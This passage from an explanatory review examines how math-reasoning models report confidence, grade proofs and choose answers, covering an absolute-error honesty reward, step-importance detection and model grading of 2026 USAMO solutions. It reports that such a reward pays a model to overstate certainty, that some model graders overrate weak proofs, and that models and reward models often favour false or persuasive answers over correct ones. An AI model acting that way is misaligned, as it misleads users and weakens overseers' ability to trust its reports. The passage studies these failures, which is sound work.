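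Ordinary training on checkable answers gives a model no reason to report doubt, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Even a reward for self-assessment may not produce calibrated probabilities. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for honesty fell with the absolute difference between the score the model gave its proof and the verifier's score. Take a proof that has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring 0. Leaving aside the rating of the explanation, a self-score of 1 earns an average of 0.70 of this reward, while a self-score of 0.7 earns

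$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.3) + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.58.$$

If the penalty is the absolute difference, the model does best by rounding its confidence up to certainty in the more likely verdict. If the penalty is the square of the difference instead, a self-score of 1 still earns 0.70, but a self-score of 0.7 earns 0.79, the highest possible value, so the model does best by reporting an accurate probability.

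Consistency may be a better guide to accuracy than a model's stated confidence. Cheng and colleagues tested their trained model on true and false versions of the same statements. It gave the two versions different verdicts in 41% of pairs, and in 84.1% of those it correctly identified the true one. Before training, the figures were 21% and 40.5%. However, users rarely have a matched pair to test, and in the other 59% of pairs the model gave both versions the same verdict, which did not show which was true.

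### Whether readers and graders can tell

The two sentences from the geometry solution, at steps 220 and 305, look equally important. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could tell such steps apart. They defined a turning point as a step that very probably changes the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. They estimated that chance by generating 50 new continuations at every step. In solutions by Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning, only 1.8% of the steps were turning points.

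Models that only read the solutions found few of the turning points. The best one beat chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. The researchers then trained models specifically for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each model rated most important. In solutions with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of these steps were turning points, about as many as the noise allowed. In solutions with correct answers, only 8% to 16% were, although a perfect judge could have reached about 72%.

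Readers may have done well on wrong answers partly because the turning point is often the line where the model states its final answer, which is easy to spot. A step can also be unimportant by this measure and still be necessary. If a model would almost certainly compute 23 − 20 next, writing it down does not change the chance of success, even though the rest of the solution depends on it. The experiment therefore shows that readers can't easily identify the steps that changed the chance of success, but it doesn't show that they can't tell whether a step is valid.

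Tests of grading give more direct evidence about validity. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the MathArena team had three models grade the same solutions and then reviewed all the grades by hand.

| Solutions written by | After human review | Graded by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Graded by Claude Opus 4.6 | Graded by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
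| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

Gemini and Claude graded the strongest solutions accurately but gave too many marks to the weaker ones. This is more likely because they missed gaps in plausible arguments, as the small judges in *SLMJury* did, than because they favoured their own solutions, since Gemini overrated Claude's solutions by 19 points and its own by 11. GPT-5.4's grades were almost identical to the final grades, so a strong model can grade these solutions accurately. But the human reviewers started from the automatic grades, so the agreement may be closer than it would have been with independent grading.

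Models also have difficulty choosing between answers. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen models compare four of their own responses to each false statement and select the best. This lowered the failure rate by only 5.4 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger one. Both still failed far more often than they would have by choosing an honest response whenever there was one, so they often chose a false proof over a correct objection. A loop of repeated checking and revision, similar to Huang and Yang's, lowered the smaller model's rate by 12.5 points with about the same computation.

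None of these results isolates the effect of style, because the weaker proofs differed from the stronger ones in substance as well as in wording. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer and colleagues (2025) studied model judges on broader tests of chat assistants and concluded that the judges gave style more weight than substance. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that human raters, and the reward models trained on their ratings, also sometimes favour persuasive answers over true ones. Developers use such ratings to train chat assistants, so the assistants can acquire the same preference. Neither the olympiad grading nor the *BrokenMath* comparison tested whether length alone makes people trust an answer more, which would require giving people longer and shorter explanations of equally accurate answers.
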